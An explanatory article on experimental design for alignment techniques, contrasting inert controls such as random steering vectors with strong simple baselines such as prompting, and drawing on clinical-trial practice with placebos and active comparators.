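# Inert controls and strong simple baselines in tests of alignment techniques

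## The two kinds of comparison and the techniques they judge

Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI model behave as its developers intend, or for noticing when it does not. Researchers test a technique by comparing it with something else, and their choice of comparison limits what they can learn. They can use an inert control, which should do nothing, such as a random change of the same size as the change under test, or a simple method that already does the job fairly well, such as a plainly worded instruction. Researchers tend to call both of these "baselines", so they are easy to confuse, but a technique can easily beat the inert control and still lose to the instruction.

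Suppose a team wants to make a chatbot less sycophantic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes sycophancy as matching the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who proposes eating only dessert at every meal. The sycophantic answer calls this a great idea, while the other brings up sugar, calories and a balanced diet.

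The team writes 1,000 questions in which the user states a mistaken opinion, asks the model all of them under four conditions, and counts the answers that agree with the user.

| Condition | What the team does to the model | Sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated arm | Nothing | 60% |
| Placebo arm | Adds a random vector to its internal numbers | 58% |
| Technique under test | Adds a learned steering vector of the same size | 40% |
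| Strong simple baseline | Puts a one-line instruction before the question | 30% |

The learned steering vector reduces sycophantic answers from 60% to 40%, while a random vector of equal size reduces them only to 58%. With 1,000 questions in each condition, the random vector's 2-point drop could well be noise, but the 18-point gap between the two vectors is too large to be explained that way. So something specific to the learned vector makes the model less sycophantic.

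It is also not worth using, at least for this purpose. The instruction brings the figure down to 30%, and it costs one sentence. To steer, the team had to collect example answers, get access to the model's internals, and try out different places and strengths for the intervention. Anyone who only wants fewer sycophantic answers should write the instruction. (The ordering is not far-fetched: prompting has often beaten steering in real benchmarks too.)

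The two verdicts are compatible because they compare the same 40% with different numbers, 58% for the random vector and 30% for the instruction. If the table left out the instruction, the write-up would report a 20-point improvement, and somebody may well install the steering vector even though the instruction reduces sycophancy more. The random vector is needed to tell whether the learned direction did anything. If the random vector had also brought sycophancy down to 41%, the learned direction would deserve almost none of the credit for the drop from 60% to 40%.

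### Arms, placebos and baselines

An *arm* is one of the conditions that an experiment compares, and the invented experiment has four. The *untreated arm* is the unmodified model. Comparing a technique with it shows whether the whole procedure changed the model's behaviour. That is a weak finding by itself, because the procedure usually includes much besides the part its inventors care about.

A *placebo arm* copies the procedure but removes the part claimed to produce the effect. What to remove depends on the claim. If the claim is that a steering vector's direction corresponds to sycophancy, the placebo applies a push of the same size in a random direction. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) ask in *Playing Devil's Advocate* whether "any push of the same size" would work. Untreated and placebo arms are both *inert controls* because they lack the technique's active ingredient. "Inert"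 describes what the experimenter intends, though. A random vector still disturbs the model and may have effects of its own, so a team should measure them.

A *strong simple baseline* is a low-effort, well-tuned method that already achieves the technique's goal and is meant to. Comparing the technique with it shows whether the technique is worth the extra effort. The baseline's strength matters as much as its simplicity. In the invented experiment, a careless instruction that left sycophancy at 50% would have made the steering vector look better only because the team had written a poor prompt.

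Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, remark that comparing steering with a prompt "can seem unfair", because developers train these models specifically to follow instructions. The objection is fair if the aim is to rank techniques by ingenuity. It matters less to someone choosing between two remedies, who can use the model's existing instruction-following training without extra work.

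Researchers can include both comparisons in one experiment with little extra work. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) use much the same arms as the invented example: an unmodified model, random directions, learned directions, and a prompt that tells the model to stay truthful. Clinical researchers have long made the same distinction between placebos and existing treatments used as *active comparators*.

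The distinction also applies to techniques that monitor a model without changing it. Suppose a team trains a detector to recognise, from a model's internal numbers, whether the model is being tested or talking to a real user. The detector might only be picking up that test questions are longer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) therefore compares its detectors with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens, and with random detectors that have matching statistics. The random detectors are the inert controls. The length rule is a simple baseline, and if it does as well as the trained detector, the trained detector does not justify its extra complexity.

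### Ways to change a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which reads the current list and adds something to it, then uses the final list to predict the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*, and researchers call the list that the layers update the *residual stream*. Activations vary with the text. The model's *weights*, or parameters, are fixed numbers set during training that determine what each layer computes.

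*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) sorts methods for adapting a trained model by where they act. Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and other methods intervene while the model generates text. Steering vectors also act during generation, by changing the activations directly.

*Prompting* means writing the input so that the model behaves as wanted. The text may be an instruction, a few worked examples, or a request to reason step by step. Developers often put standing instructions in a *system prompt*, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes as the overarching instructions the model receives before any conversation starts. To reduce sycophancy, Genadi and colleagues use a system prompt that tells the model, among other things, not to agree blindly with users who are wrong. Prompting requires no access to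 weights or activations, so it also works on models available only through a company's website or programming interface.

*Fine-tuning* means training the model further on chosen examples, for instance on answers that politely correct a mistaken user. The training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model gives the desired answers a higher probability. In full fine-tuning every weight can move, and the result is a second model as large as the first. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, is the usual economy version. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and train only a correction to it, which they write as the product of two thin matrices:

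$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the correction is also zero and training begins from exactly the original model. After training, developers can add $BA$ into $W_0$, and the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

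A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The commonest recipe for finding one is *difference-in-means*. Panickssery and colleagues take multiple-choice questions and append to each, in turn, the letter of the sycophantic answer and the letter of the other answer. They run both versions through the model, record the activations at the letter, subtract one list from the other, and average the results over all the pairs. In symbols, for $N$ pairs at a given layer:

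$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the list of activations for the sycophantic version of question $i$, and $h_i^{-}$ is the list for its counterpart. Because both versions share the same question, whatever the activations encode about its topic or wording should mostly cancel out, ideally leaving the difference between agreeing and not agreeing. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, don't pair the examples. They subtract the average of all the negative examples from the average of all the positive ones, which gives the same vector when the data are paired.

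To steer, researchers add a multiple of the vector to the activations at the chosen layer while the model writes its answer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction. Because $v$ points towards sycophancy in this example, the team would choose a negative $\alpha$. In a toy case with three activations, the sycophantic examples might average (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and the honest ones (1.0, 0.5, 1.5), which gives a steering vector of (1.0, 0, −0.5). With $\alpha = -2$, activations of (1.8, 0.2, 0.9) become (−0.2, 0.2, 1.9). The second number does not change because the two averages are equal there.

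Real models have far longer lists. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Raj (2026) steers in *How Far Can You Steer?*, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in its residual stream. The researcher has to choose both the layer and $\alpha$, and too strong a push can damage abilities unrelated to the target or turn the output into repetitive nonsense.

### Ways to read a model

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds everything up, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

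$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which does the squeezing, $w$ is the list of learned weights, and $b$ is a constant. To build a probe for sycophancy, researchers collect answers labelled sycophantic or honest, record the activations for each, and fit $w$ and $b$ by logistic regression so that the sycophantic ones score high. An answer contains many tokens, so the probe must also combine their scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which traces linear probes to Alain and Bengio's work in 2016, averages over the tokens in its basic version. Probes need little extra computation to run as monitors, because the model computes the activations anyway. Researchers can also use $w$ as a steering vector, although a direction that separates two sets of examples well does not necessarily change behaviour when added.

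Probes and difference-in-means both require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, does not. It is a separate small network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from it:

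$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak entries to zero. Training penalises inaccurate copies and the use of many features at once, so most entries of $z$ are zero for any one token. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one recognisable idea, such as baseball or flattery. The features come without labels, so a person, or nowadays often another language model, has to read the texts that activate a feature and label it. A researcher can then detect the idea by reading the feature's entry in $z$. To steer the model, the researcher can add the feature's row of the decoder matrix to the activations, or hold its entry in $z$ at a fixed high value.

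Whether any of these techniques serves as a baseline depends on the comparison. A linear probe is the simple baseline when the new technique is an SAE, but it is the technique under test when the baseline is a rule about prompt length.

### Scoring the arms

Counting sycophantic answers means reading them, and 4,000 is a lot to read, so most teams use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's outputs against written criteria. The criteria can be as simple as whether an answer is correct, with the true answer supplied. Wu and colleagues have their judge give each steered answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the intended concept, how well it responds to the instruction, and how fluent it is. They then take the harmonic mean of the three scores, which low scores pull down more than they would an ordinary average. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 0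 gets 0 overall instead of 1.33, so a method can't score well by inserting the concept into gibberish. A judge measures agreement with the criteria as that particular model applies them, so its errors affect the results. Anthropic has people spot-check the judge it uses in its sycophancy tests.

Detectors need a different measure because a probe outputs a score without setting the threshold for an alarm. The usual choice is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positive examples caught against the share of negative examples wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one. If a probe gives two sycophantic answers 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sycophantic answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairings,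 so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is useful for comparing detectors whose scores are on different scales. But it doesn't show how many of a detector's alarms will be false in use, which depends on the threshold the deployer picks and on how rare the behavior is. If only one answer in a thousand is sycophantic, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can still raise many false alarms for every sycophantic answer it catches.

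## Why clinical trials use both placebos and active comparators

Drug researchers were using both placebos and active comparators long before researchers began steering language models, and they have worked out in some detail what each comparison can prove. Their standard reference is the E10 guideline. The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common testing rules for Europe, Japan and the United States, finished it in July 2000. The US Food and Drug Administration published the American edition as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001).

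Companies use active comparators both to rank treatments and to show indirectly that a new drug works, by finding that it does about as well as an old one that works. This inference is weaker than it looks, and ICH devotes much of the guideline to explaining why.

### What a placebo controls for

In a drug trial, the placebo matches the real treatment in colour, we, taste and smell but lacks the drug. It helps control for the placebo effect, the improvement people feel because they think they are taking medicine, but ICH says in its E10 guideline that this is not its only or main benefit.

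Patients in trials get better for many reasons besides the drug. Some illnesses clear up by themselves. People also tend to join a trial when their symptoms are at their worst, so many would feel better a few weeks later whatever they took, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Some patients take other medicines, and a doctor who hopes the drug works may score a doubtful case as an improvement. Researchers control for all of this by assigning patients to drug or placebo at random and blinding the trial, so that neither the patients nor the staff who treat and assess them know who is getting what. Influences other than the drug's pharmacology then affect both groups about equally, and subtracting one group's average result from the other's removes them.

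These other influences can be large. In a trial of St John's wort for depression, patients on placebo started with an average score of 22.7 on a standard symptom scale and improved by about 9 points in eight weeks. A researcher who only compared patients before and after treatment would have credited almost any pill with that improvement.

An untreated group is a poorer control than a placebo group because nobody can blind it. Patients who know they are on the drug may report more improvement because they expect it, and may be more willing to stay in the trial. Assessors may overlook improvement in patients they know are untreated. ICH therefore recommends an untreated group only where blinding is impractical, for instance because the drug's toxicity makes it obvious who is taking it, and where the outcome is objective enough that expectations matter little. Blinding the assessors helps,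 but patients and doctors still know who is getting the drug.

Some placebos do have effects of their own. Researchers who test a skin cream usually give the control group the same cream without the drug, and the cream alone may soothe the skin. The comparison still isolates what the drug adds. If the cream base irritates the skin, though, the full product could beat the base and still be no better than leaving the skin alone, so ICH suggests an untreated arm as well, to measure the total effect of drug and base. (A random steering vector that garbles a model's answers creates the same difficulty.)

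Separate placebo-controlled trials cannot show which of two drugs is better. Suppose one drug beats placebo by 6 points in its trial and a rival beats placebo by 4 points in another. The first drug may be better, or its trial may have enrolled patients who respond more readily. Conditions differ too much between trials to tell, so a doctor choosing between the drugs needs a trial that includes both.

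### Two uses of an active comparator

If a new drug beats an existing one in a trial, the new drug works, unless the old one was harmful. This holds even if patients got too low a dose of the old drug. But the result shows that the new drug is better than the old one only if the researchers gave the old one to suitable patients, at a proper dose and on a proper schedule.

Often nobody expects a new drug to be more effective than the old one, but it may have another advantage, such as milder side effects. The company then only needs to show that patients lose little by switching. It runs a *non-inferiority* trial, which tries to rule out that the new drug is worse than the old one by more than a fixed amount, the *non-inferiority margin*. Companies also use these trials as evidence that the new drug works at all, reasoning that it must work if it is about as good as an old drug that works.

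The trouble is that two treatments also look alike when neither worked. Let $T$, $A$ and $P$ be the average improvements that the test drug, the active comparator and a placebo would produce under the conditions of one particular trial. The effect of the test drug is then

$$T - P = (T - A) + (A - P)$$

A trial with only the two drugs measures $T - A$. It doesn't measure $A - P$, the comparator's advantage over placebo, so researchers have to take that from earlier trials and assume it still holds. If the comparator had no effect in this trial, a tie between the drugs means the test drug had no effect either.

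Researchers declare non-inferiority if the whole confidence interval for $T - A$ (the range of differences compatible with the data) lies above $-M$, where $M$ is the non-inferiority margin. ICH requires $M$ to be no larger than the smallest advantage over placebo that the comparator can reliably be expected to have. If $T - A$ is greater than $-M$ and $A - P$ is at least $M$, their sum, $T - P$, must be greater than zero, so the test drug beats placebo even though the trial didn't compare them directly.

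In a hypothetical trial, researchers compare a new painkiller with an established one that beat placebo by at least 10 points on a 100-point pain scale in earlier trials. They want the new drug to keep at least half of that benefit, so they set the margin at 5 points. The new drug comes out 2 points worse, with a confidence interval from 4.5 points worse to 0.5 points better, which is within the margin. If the established drug's benefit over placebo was also 10 points in this trial, the new drug's benefit was at least 5.5 points.

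But suppose that many patients in both groups forgot their tablets, so the established drug would have beaten placebo by only 3 points. The same interval would then allow the new drug to be 1.5 points worse than placebo. Counting pills might reveal the missed doses, but the researchers could not tell from the pain scores how much of the effect was lost, because nobody in the trial took a placebo.

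### Assay sensitivity

ICH calls a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one *assay sensitivity*. Without it, a trial meant to show that a drug beats placebo will fail, which is disappointing but not dangerous, whereas a trial meant to show non-inferiority may succeed even if the drug does nothing.

Careless work therefore makes it harder to show that a drug beats a placebo and easier to show that it matches another drug, because missed tablets, wrong diagnoses and patients who would have recovered anyway all shrink the difference between treatments. Blinding also gives less protection than usual when the comparison is with another drug, since an assessor who knows that every patient is on an active drug may be inclined to score borderline cases as successes in both groups.

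In *Choice of Control in Clinical Trials*, Huitfeldt, Danielson and colleagues (2001) critique E10 on behalf of statisticians in the European drug industry. They think ICH makes too much of the missing incentive, because a sponsor always gains from consistent measurement. Noisy data widen the confidence interval and make non-inferiority harder to show. ICH acknowledges this effect, and the critics concede that sloppiness can also bias the difference between treatments towards zero, which can let a useless drug through. They rely on audits, trained assessors and electronic monitoring of doses to prevent this.

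When a trial has no placebo group, the case for its assay sensitivity rests on two requirements. Similar past trials must have regularly separated effective drugs from ineffective ones, and the new trial must have resembled them in its patients, doses, measurements and quality. Antibiotic trials for many infections meet the first requirement easily, because antibiotics cure far more patients than recover unaided in the same period. Trials in depression, anxiety, dementia, angina and seasonal allergies often do not. According to ICH, the standard drugs for these conditions work, but they don't beat placebo reliably enough for anyone to name a minimum effect. When such failures are more than occasional and unexplained, a trial without a placebo group is interpretable only if the new drug beats the comparator.

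### Adding a third arm

Researchers can measure $A - P$ instead of assuming it by running a *three-arm trial*, which randomises patients to the test drug, a placebo or an active comparator. If the comparator beats the placebo and the test drug does not, the trial was able to detect a working drug and the test drug fell short. If neither beats the placebo, the trial may have been unable to detect a working drug. The table gives ICH's summary of what the main designs can establish.

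| Aim | Placebo only | Active comparator, non-inferiority | Active comparator, superiority | Placebo and active comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show that an effect exists | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Measure the effect's absolute size | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Compare treatments | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

Both entries of "possibly" depend on historical evidence that trials of this kind can detect drug effects.

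In its draft *Reflection paper on the need for active control in therapeutic areas* (2010), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) called the three-arm trial, which includes a new drug, an established drug and a placebo, a scientific gold standard where feasible. The agency noted that including the established drug can also protect the company. A good new antidepressant may fail to beat placebo in a poor trial, but if an established antidepressant fails in the same trial, the company has a reason not to abandon the new one. Companies can also assign fewer patients to placebo than to either drug, which makes recruitment easier.

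### The Hypericum Depression Trial

A trial of St John's wort (*Hypericum perforatum*), a herbal remedy for depression, shows how much the interpretation of a result can depend on having both controls. In *Effect of Hypericum perforatum (St John's Wort) in Major Depressive Disorder*, the Hypericum Depression Trial Study Group (2002) randomised 340 outpatients at 12 US clinics to the herb, a placebo or sertraline, an established antidepressant. The main comparison was between the herb and the placebo. Sertraline was included to check whether the trial could detect the effect of a drug already known to work.

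Patients had moderately severe depression, with scores of at least 20 on the Hamilton Depression Scale. The two primary outcomes after eight weeks were the average change in that score and the share of patients with a full response. A full response meant a score of 8 or less and a clinician's rating of "much" or "very much" improved. Secondary outcomes included the clinician's improvement rating by itself.

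| | St John's wort | Placebo | Sertraline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in Hamilton score | −8.68 | −9.20 | −10.53 |
| Full response | 23.9% | 31.9% | 24.8% |
| Clinician's improvement rating (lower is better) | 2.50 | 2.45 | 2.04 |

St John's wort did slightly worse than placebo on both primary outcomes, but neither difference was statistically significant (P = 0.59 for the Hamilton score and 0.21 for full response). Sertraline did not clearly beat placebo either. Its 1.33-point advantage on the Hamilton scale could easily be due to chance (P = 0.18), and fewer patients had a full response on sertraline than on placebo.

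Without the placebo group, the trial would show full-response rates of 23.9% for St John's wort and 24.8% for sertraline, and a reader could conclude that the herb works as well as the antidepressant. The investigators warn against this mistake. Without the sertraline group, the trial would look like clear evidence that St John's wort doesn't work. With all three groups, that evidence is weaker, because the trial also failed to detect an effect of sertraline, which other trials have shown to work.

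The trial still provides some evidence against St John's wort. Sertraline beat placebo on the clinician's improvement rating (P = 0.02) and did at least slightly better on the other secondary outcomes, while St John's wort showed no convincing advantage on any measure. The investigators called its complete lack of encouraging trends "noteworthy". One significant result among five secondary outcomes is weak evidence that the trial could detect a working drug, but the trial was probably weak rather than entirely insensitive. It had enough patients to detect a standardised effect (the difference between groups divided by the spread between patients) of about 0.40, but sertraline's effect on the Hamilton scale was 0.24, which is typical of antidepressants. The investigators add that established antidepressants fail to beat placebo in up to 35% of trials.

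Dosing may have contributed. Clinicians could raise St John's wort to the top of its permitted range, but the protocol capped sertraline during these eight weeks at half of its highest recommended dose, and only 36% of sertraline patients reached even the cap. Blinding was also imperfect. At eight weeks, 66% of clinicians' guesses were right for patients on sertraline, compared with 36% for placebo and 29% for St John's wort. Sertraline often causes diarrhoea and nausea, which can reveal that a patient is taking it. But patients who guessed that they were on sertraline improved no more than those who guessed wrong, so the imperfect blinding probably didn't distort the symptom scores much.

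Other trials of St John's wort used only one of the two controls. *Effectiveness of St John's wort in major depression* reports a 2001 comparison with placebo alone, in which the investigators concluded that the herb was not effective. The trial could not show whether a standard antidepressant would have done better in those patients. *St John's Wort and Major Depression* summarises a 2005 trial by Szegedi and colleagues, who tested another extract for non-inferiority to the antidepressant paroxetine in 251 German outpatients. A finding of non-inferiority would be convincing only if paroxetine was effective in that trial, which is a lot to assume in depression.

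In another three-arm trial, *A Double-blind, randomized trial of St John's wort, fluoxetine, and placebo*, St John's wort significantly outperformed fluoxetine but showed only a trend toward outperforming placebo. The investigators attributed this to a sample a quarter smaller than planned. Still, the results suggest that fluoxetine did little for these patients, and that anyone who saw only the comparison with fluoxetine would have overestimated the herb's benefit.

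In hindsight, caution about the 2002 result seems sensible. *Defined Natural Products as Adjunctive Therapies* reports that, in 18 placebo-controlled trials with 2,922 patients, those given St John's wort were about one and a half times as likely to respond as those given placebo. The results varied widely, and they support some standardised extracts for mild to moderate depression. They do not show that the extract in the Hypericum trial works in more severe cases.

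### What makes a comparison fair

An active comparator is informative only if the trial tests it fairly. ICH E10 singles out the dose, the choice of patients and the choice of outcomes as factors that affect fairness.

Too low a dose makes the comparator look ineffective, and too high a dose makes it look hard to tolerate. Researchers may need to test several doses of the comparator before they can convincingly claim that the new drug is better. A carelessly worded prompt used as a baseline is like an underdosed comparator. A trial also favours the new drug if many of its patients have already tried the old one without success. Such a trial can help doctors whose patients have run out of options, but it doesn't show which drug is better for someone who has tried neither.

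The choice of outcome can favour one treatment even when both are given correctly. If a trial compares two painkillers after dental surgery, giving the most weight to early pain favours the one that acts faster, while giving it to later pain favours the one that lasts longer. ICH's more serious example is a clot-dissolving drug that prevents deaths after heart attacks but causes more strokes. It may look better than its comparator if researchers count only deaths, but worse if they count deaths and disabling strokes together.

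Schizophrenia research shows what can happen when the sponsor makes these choices. Once newer antipsychotics had become standard, their manufacturers tested them against one another and got contradictory results. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of such trials, 33 of them funded by companies. They replaced the drug names in 30 sponsored abstracts with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", removed the doses, and asked two physicians who did not know the sponsors to judge which drug did better. The physicians chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. The proportion was similar among the peer-reviewed abstracts, at 19 of 21.

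No single ranking of average effectiveness can produce the circle in the title. So Heres and colleagues read the full reports for ways in which the designs could have favoured the sponsor, and found several problems with doses. Evidence from the mid-1990s indicated that the best range for risperidone was 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement-related side effects with no extra benefit. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its own trials, while rivals consistently used more, in some cases allowing up to 12 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg although 20 mg was its most effective dose. Olanzapine also has an advantage in short trials because doctors can start it at a full dose, while they have to increase the doses of some of the other drugs gradually.

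The selection of patients raised similar doubts. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when trials compared several newer drugs with it, so some participants could have already tried it without benefit. Few reports stated whether the investigators had excluded such patients. Heres and colleagues also question the value of comparing weight gain between a drug that rarely causes it and one that is notorious for it. They criticise sponsors who claimed non-inferiority for a drug that might have just over 60% of the comparator's effect, and reports that described favourable results at length but put unfavourable ones in a brief sentence at the end.

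None of this proves that the design choices caused the wins. Heres and colleagues acknowledge this, and consider most of the problems subtle and not deliberate. Later evidence supports part of their case. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found a consistent order, with olanzapine ahead of risperidone and risperidone ahead of quetiapine. Clozapine beat risperidone only at doses above 400 mg a day, and Heres and colleagues had criticized trials whose average clozapine dose was below that. But accounting for sponsorship made little difference to the pooled symptom scores. Sponsors may have influenced which results were emphasized more than the scores themselves.

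### The dispute over giving patients a placebo

Three-arm trials solve the inferential problem by giving some patients a placebo even though an effective drug exists. Regulators, doctors and statisticians have disagreed for decades about whether this is acceptable.

The World Medical Association (WMA) limits the use of placebos in its Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of ethical principles for medical research. According to the WMA's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, the 2000 revision called for placebo-controlled trials only where no proven treatment exists. The 2024 text is more permissive. Researchers must still, as a rule, test a new treatment against the best proven one. They may use a placebo or no treatment if no proven treatment exists, or if there are compelling methodological reasons and the patients who don't receive the best proven treatment run no additional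 risk of serious or irreversible harm. The WMA adds that researchers must take extreme care not to abuse this second exception.

The strict wording of 2000 would have ruled out the placebo arm of the Hypericum trial, because sertraline was a proven treatment. (The trial had finished recruiting by June of that year.) Under the 2024 wording, the acceptability of the placebo arm would depend on whether eight weeks without an effective drug could do serious harm. The investigators had excluded people at risk of suicide, which removed the clearest danger but also made the participants less typical of people with depression.

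ICH's position is close to the later wording. Researchers should generally not withhold a treatment that prevents death or irreversible harm. In other cases, they may ask patients to accept a placebo, even if it means some discomfort, as long as the patients aren't pressured and know what treatments they are delaying. ICH also says that using an active comparator doesn't remove the ethical problem, because patients on the new drug still go without the standard treatment, and the new drug may turn out to be useless or harmful.

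In a position statement on the revised Declaration, the EMA defended placebos on public health grounds. It argued that banning them wherever proven treatments exist would make it impossible to get reliable evidence about new medicines, including alternatives for patients who need them. The argument is strongest for illnesses such as depression, where a tie between two drugs is weak evidence that either works. *The placebo arm in clinical studies for treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* (2012) likewise explains that regulators still demand placebo arms in psychiatry because many trials there fail and assay sensitivity cannot be assumed.

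Huitfeldt and colleagues accept that placebo-controlled trials are more credible as proof of efficacy, but accuse ICH of playing down their drawbacks. Side effects can reveal who is on the drug, as they partly did with sertraline. Investigators may have to restrict a placebo trial to mild or early cases, which leaves doctors unsure how well the drug works in other patients. ICH's suggested compromises also don't resolve the ethical objection. Assigning fewer patients to placebo, for example, doesn't help those who still get it. The critics expected companies to eventually rely on non-inferiority trials for most illnesses, and complained that ICH had given them no method for calculating the margin, a gap the guideline acknowledges.

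Several of these critics worked for large companies, which would have welcomed clearer rules, but their point about margins is serious. ICH itself describes a case with no good solution. Giving patients a placebo instead of a clot-dissolving drug after a heart attack would be unethical. But newer procedures for reopening arteries may have changed how much those drugs help, so the old trials no longer provide a reliable margin for a non-inferiority trial.

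The EMA's 2010 draft addressed the opposite omission, trials with a placebo and no active comparator. European law does not require a new medicine to be as good as existing ones, partly because different medicines suit different people. A company can therefore get a drug approved without showing how it compares with existing ones. The EMA wanted a placebo arm wherever it was ethical and feasible, and would decide case by case whether to expect an active comparator as well. It considered an active comparator particularly important if a less effective drug could leave patients with lasting harm, or if the new drug had serious safety problems. In those cases, the same trial would usually have to include both drugs, because the agency regarded comparisons with past trials as "notoriously unreliable".

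The Medicines in Europe Forum (2011), together with an international society of drug bulletins and an association of health insurers, called the proposal "completely unacceptable" and contrary to the WMA's ethical rules and ICH's guidelines. The EMA nevertheless lists a guideline under the same title, *Need for active control in therapeutic areas*, as currently effective.

### Add-on trials

Researchers can often use a placebo without withholding treatment from anyone. In an *add-on trial*, every patient receives the standard treatment plus either the new drug or a placebo, assigned at random. Trials of drugs for cancer, epilepsy and heart failure commonly use this design. If the group given the new drug does better, that shows that adding the drug improves on standard care alone.

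The design works only if standard treatment leaves room for improvement, which E10 describes as almost always the case. It also tends to work best when the two drugs act by different mechanisms. If both block the same process, the first may already have done most of what the second could do. Huitfeldt and colleagues warn that this can make the new drug look weaker than it is, and that researchers may need very large trials to detect the small remaining improvement.

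Suppose patients with epilepsy would have ten seizures a month without treatment, four on the standard drug, and three when the new drug is added. The new drug is useful as an addition, but the trial doesn't show what it does alone. It might reduce ten seizures to nine, or to three. To find out, researchers would need a *factorial* design with four groups, who receive neither drug, only the old one, only the new one, or both. Such a trial established that aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase each prevent deaths after a heart attack, and that their benefits add up. In epilepsy, a group with no drug would bring back the original ethical problem.

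In a *replacement study*, researchers start with an add-on trial, then gradually withdraw the standard drug from both groups and see who stays well. They have used this design to test whether a new epilepsy drug works by itself and whether patients who depend on steroids can manage with a substitute.

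## How to build an inert control for an alignment technique

An inert control omits the part of an alignment technique that is supposed to produce its effect, just as a placebo pill omits the drug. A researcher building one first has to decide which part that is. For a steering vector, it is usually the vector's direction.

To build an inert control, a team names the ingredient being tested, removes it, and keeps everything else the same. The last step takes the most care, because "everything else" includes the prompt's length and layout, the amount of training, the number of attempts the model gets, and the tuning effort. If a team tries 50 combinations of layer and strength for its learned vector and reports the best one, part of the reported gain is luck, and a random vector tried at a single setting has no such advantage. The team can avoid this by choosing the setting on one set of questions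 and comparing the two vectors on another.

| Technique | Ingredient claimed to do the work | Placebo arm |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Its direction | A random direction, equally long |
| Steering vector from labelled pairs | The link between examples and labels | The same recipe with shuffled labels |
| Linear probe | Information in the activations | The same probe trained on arbitrary labels |
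| Sparse autoencoder | The features it learns | The same network with random features |
| Prompt with feedback on an error | What the feedback reports | The same layout without that information |
| Fine-tuning on tasks and errors | The match between each task and its error | The same examples, mismatched |

### Four controls for a steering vector

The weakest control is the same model with no steering vector added. If the steered model behaves differently from this control, the cause may be the vector's direction or just the disturbance from adding any vector of that size.

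The researcher can test the second explanation with a random vector of the same length as the learned vector. To make one, the researcher draws each number independently from a normal distribution and rescales the result. This method favours no direction over any other, so researchers call such vectors *isotropic*.

The recipe could also leave a mark of its own. All the activations come from, say, multiple-choice questions about opinions, and averaging their differences may produce a vector that affects such questions whatever the labels mean. A vector built from *shuffled labels* tests for this. For each pair of examples, the researcher tosses a coin and on tails swaps the sycophantic and honest versions before subtracting:

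$$v_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The examples and the arithmetic stay the same, but the labels no longer carry consistent information.

Vectors of equal length can still disturb a model by very different amounts, because its later layers respond strongly to some directions and barely to others. Researchers can match vectors on the disturbance itself, which they measure with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the untreated model gives each possible next token $x$ the probability $p(x)$ and the steered model gives it $q(x)$, the divergence is

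$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. If a model gives two words 50% each and steering changes this to 70% and 30%, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.3)$, or about 0.087. The researcher measures the divergence the learned vector causes on prompts unrelated to the target behaviour, then adjusts the strength of each random vector until it causes about the same divergence.

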